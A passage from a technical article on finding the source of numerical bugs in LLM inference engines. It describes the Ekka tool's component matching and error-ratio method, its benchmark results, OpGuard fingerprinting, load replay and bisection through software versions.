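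Gu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a problem about a food order. Two sandwiches cost $15, two bags of chips cost $3 and two cookies cost $2, with a 20% delivery fee and a $5 tip. The output from Hugging Face Transformers added 15, 3 and 2 to get 20 and reached the correct total of $29. The output from vLLM found the same three prices but added 15, 15 and 15 to get 45. It then gave a total of $100, although $45 plus the fee and tip is $59.

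A replay could have flagged the second and third "15", but it would not have shown why vLLM produced them. A damaged cache, a faulty kernel or a badly loaded layer might have caused the same mistake. To narrow down the cause, the developers had to compare the model's internal values in the two programs.

At the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Gu and colleagues presented Ekka, a system that automates this comparison. Ekka takes a model, some prompts, and the settings for a suspect engine and a trusted one. It runs both engines and records the output of every component, in order. A language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main tests) then analyses the records in three steps.

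#### Matching the components

Transformers and vLLM divide the same model into different components. To calculate attention, each layer first turns its input into queries, keys and values. Transformers has a separate component for each, while vLLM calculates all three in one. Components with the same name can also do different things. Both programs have a RotaryEmbedding component, which deals with token positions, but in Transformers it calculates the sines and cosines for a rotation, while in vLLM it applies the rotation to the queries and keys.

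Ekka first condenses each model into a short outline that lists repeated layers only once. The language model pairs up the components and can look up the source code when a name is unclear. Ordinary software checks that the components exist, removes the paired ones, and sends the rest back to the language model. Every component must have either a match or an explanation of why it has none.

#### Making the outputs comparable

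Paired components may still arrange their outputs differently. For S tokens, Transformers might produce a query array of 1 × S × 1,024 and key and value arrays of 1 × S × 512 each, while vLLM produces a single array of S × 2,048. The language model writes a short program that drops the first dimension of the three Transformers arrays and joins them side by side into one S × 2,048 array, matching vLLM's.

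Two arrays can have the same shape without being the right ones to compare, so Ekka provides tools that compare their sums or look for a few of one array's values in the other. It also has a library of examples from models that score equally well on both engines. When the language model wrote the programs in one attempt without these aids, it aligned about 7% of the components correctly, compared with about 88% for the full system.

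#### Measuring the error

Even correct components give slightly different results, and the size of the difference varies from one component to another. A fixed tolerance would be too strict for some and too loose for others. Ekka instead compares the suspect engine's error with the reference's own rounding error:

R = ‖s − f‖ / (‖r − f‖ + ε),

where s is the suspect engine's output, r is the reference's output at the same low precision, f is the reference's output at full precision, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The double bars mean the length of the difference: the square root of the sum of the squares.

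Suppose a component outputs 1.003 and 2.004 at full precision. In bf16, the reference gives 1.000 and 2.000, so its error is √(0.003² + 0.004²) = 0.005.

| | Output | Error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference in bf16 | (1.0000, 2.0000) | 0.005 | 1 |
| Correct engine | (1.0078, 2.0000) | 0.006 | 1.25 |
| Faulty engine | (1.0547, 1.9375) | 0.084 | 17 |

The correct engine rounded the first number up instead of down, which barely changes the ratio. The faulty engine's error is about 17 times as large as rounding would cause. Gu and colleagues measured a ratio of 17.00 at the attention operation in the Gemma 3 bug.

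An error in one component usually affects every component after it, so many of the later ratios will be high too. Ekka therefore looks for the earliest component at which the ratio rises above 1.5 and stays there. Suppose the ratios, in order, are 1.0, 0.9, 6.2, 1.1, 1.0, 17, 12, 14 and 11. The 6.2 is probably an alignment mistake, because the next ratio is back to normal. The component with a ratio of 17 is the most likely source of the error. Ekka lists the three most likely components, with reasons.

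### How well Ekka works

Gu and colleagues tested Ekka on 17 real bugs in vLLM and SGLang whose causes were already known. Ekka identified the faulty component in 80% of single attempts, and in 88% of cases when it had five attempts. Each attempt could name three components, so the first one named may have been right less often. A diagnosis cost about $30 in language-model fees, excluding the computing time needed to reproduce the bug.

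On nine of the bugs, Ekka succeeded in 84% of first attempts, compared with 60% and 48% for two general-purpose coding agents. Those agents used the same language model as Ekka and had the bug report, source code and a program that reproduced the fault. Much of Ekka's advantage comes from the software around the language model. Ekka's success rate fell to 47% without the checks on component matching, and to 39% without the alignment tools and examples.

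The difference was clearest on the Gemma 3 bug. With a weaker language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Ekka found the cause in all five attempts, while one of the coding agents found it once and the other never did. Gu and colleagues report that weaker agents often followed irrelevant parts of the code, while Ekka had the measured errors to guide it.

Correct and faulty components had clearly different ratios. Gu and colleagues compared correct engines on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, in both 16-bit and 8-bit formats. In every comparison, at least 99% of the ratios were below 1.41. The faulty components in the nine bugs had ratios from 3.13 to 1,093.75. Raising the threshold from 1.5 to 2.5 hardly changed Ekka's accuracy.

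This gap may be narrower for other faults. The nine bugs do not include the one where a bf16 running total accumulated rounding errors, and a fault like that could be harder to distinguish from normal rounding. The ratio is also a poor guide to how serious a bug is, since the lowest value, 3.13, came from a different Gemma 3 bug, in SGLang, that made the model produce garbage.

Gu and colleagues used only 12 of the 36 faults in model code or kernels from their survey, along with five newer ones. They left out nine because the models were too large for their hardware, seven because they needed particular chips, and four because they involved features that Ekka does not handle. The other four needed old software or very specific timing or text lengths. The 80% figure therefore applies to bugs that are fairly easy to reproduce, and a provider with a very large model might do worse.

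Ekka also found the causes of four bugs that users had reported but developers had not yet resolved, and the developers confirmed all four. One was the missing start token in Gemma 3. The others were a speech-recognition fault in vLLM, a kernel fault that affected Qwen 2 in SGLang, and a normalisation mistake that garbled the text in generated images. The Qwen 2 bug is also one of the 17 in the benchmark. Gu and colleagues do not report how many open bugs they tried it on.

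Ekka only identifies a component, so an engineer still has to find the mistake inside it. If the reference has the same bug, the ratio stays near 1 and Ekka does not detect it. Like any comparison of internal values, it would also miss a fault in the sampler.

### Faults that do not repeat on demand

Ekka works only if the difference appears every time the provider runs the request. Gu and colleagues consider it less suitable for concurrency faults, where requests or parallel operations interfere with each other, and for hardware corruption. It may also fail when recording the internal values makes the fault disappear. Debugging tools sometimes had this effect on Anthropic's top-k bug.

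For these faults, the provider can learn a lot by repeating the request under controlled conditions. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a method that ByteDance uses to debug model training. They remove harmless causes of variation by fixing the random seeds, the data order, the choice of library kernels and the order in which chips add their results. They deliberately do not control the timing of threads and GPU operations. If two runs still differ, they suspect either a kernel whose result depends on timing or, when the inputs and kernel are identical, a faulty chip.

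The same reasoning applies to serving once the provider has replaced any kernels that use atomic adds. The provider can then repeat the request several times on the original machine and on another of the same type.

| Result | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The same fault on both machines | Software or settings | Ekka, or a search through software versions |
| The same fault every time, but only on the original machine | A defective chip, or different software on that machine | Compare the software, then test the chip |
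| Results that vary on both machines | A kernel that depends on timing | Replace kernels one at a time |
| Results that vary only on the original machine | An intermittent chip fault | Take the machine out of service and run the original workload on it |
| No fault on either machine | Dependence on load, or a rare fault | Restore the recorded load |

Zhou and colleagues find where two runs diverge by recording a short fingerprint of the data entering and leaving each main operation. The fingerprints must match exactly, so there is no tolerance to choose, and the first mismatch shows where to start looking. In one case, an alert went off after more than 3,000 steps of training on about a thousand GPUs. The loss, the main measure of training error, was identical to that of a correct run up to step 3,080 and differed by only 0.00001 at step 3,081. Engineers spent five days switching settings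 and replacing kernels without success. The cause was a timing fault that corrupted a few rows of a table when certain rare combinations of tokens appeared.

Zhou and colleagues report that the method helped diagnose 20 production bugs and cut diagnosis time from days to minutes. These bugs were all in training, which is easier to repeat because the data comes from a fixed set. A serving provider can repeat only what it has logged. Exact comparison also requires both runs to do arithmetic in the same order, whereas Ekka can compare engines that round differently.

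Fingerprints may also help with bugs that disappear during debugging. OpGuard computes them in the same queue of GPU work as the operation being checked, without adding waits between queues. This should disturb the timing less than copying every internal value, though it still adds some work. A provider can start with the tokens it already logs, add one kind of recording at a time, and check after each addition that the fault still occurs at the same rate.

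#### Restoring the load

If a fault appears only on a busy server, the provider has to recreate the surrounding traffic from the logged arrival times, cancellations and batch sizes. It can then search for the request that causes the fault by replacing half of the other requests with harmless ones of the same length and checking whether the fault remains. If a single request is responsible, six rounds of halving will find it among 64.

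Deleting half the requests would change the batch size, which might itself be the cause of the fault. Halving can also fail if the fault occurs only when two particular requests are batched together, because it will disappear once they are separated. The provider then has to remove smaller groups.

Testing for an intermittent fault takes several runs in each round. One clear failure shows that the fault is still there, but if it appears in 20% of runs, the provider needs 14 runs without it to be 95% confident that it has gone, because 0.8¹⁴ is about 0.04.

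#### Searching through software versions

When an older release works and a newer one doesn't, the provider can find the change responsible by bisection, which means testing the version halfway between them and repeating this on whichever half contains the change. With 200 changes between the two releases, this takes at most eight tests. For the fault that appears in 20% of runs, each test should require 23 clean runs instead of 14 before a version counts as working, because one wrong result would send the search in the wrong direction. The provider should keep the weights, prompts, hardware and load the same throughout, and explicitly set any options whose defaults changed between releases.

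Bisection finds the change that made the fault appear, which may not be the change that contains the mistake. At Anthropic, for example, removing a workaround exposed an older fault in the approximate top-k code. Bisection would have identified the removal, but engineers would still have had to work out what the workaround had been hiding.

The provider can test any diagnosis by reversing only the suspected change and scoring new answers under the load that triggered the alarm. If the diagnosis is right, the scores should return to the range of the honest pool, and the fault should come back when the provider reapplies the change. If the scores improve but stay outside that range, there is probably a second fault.
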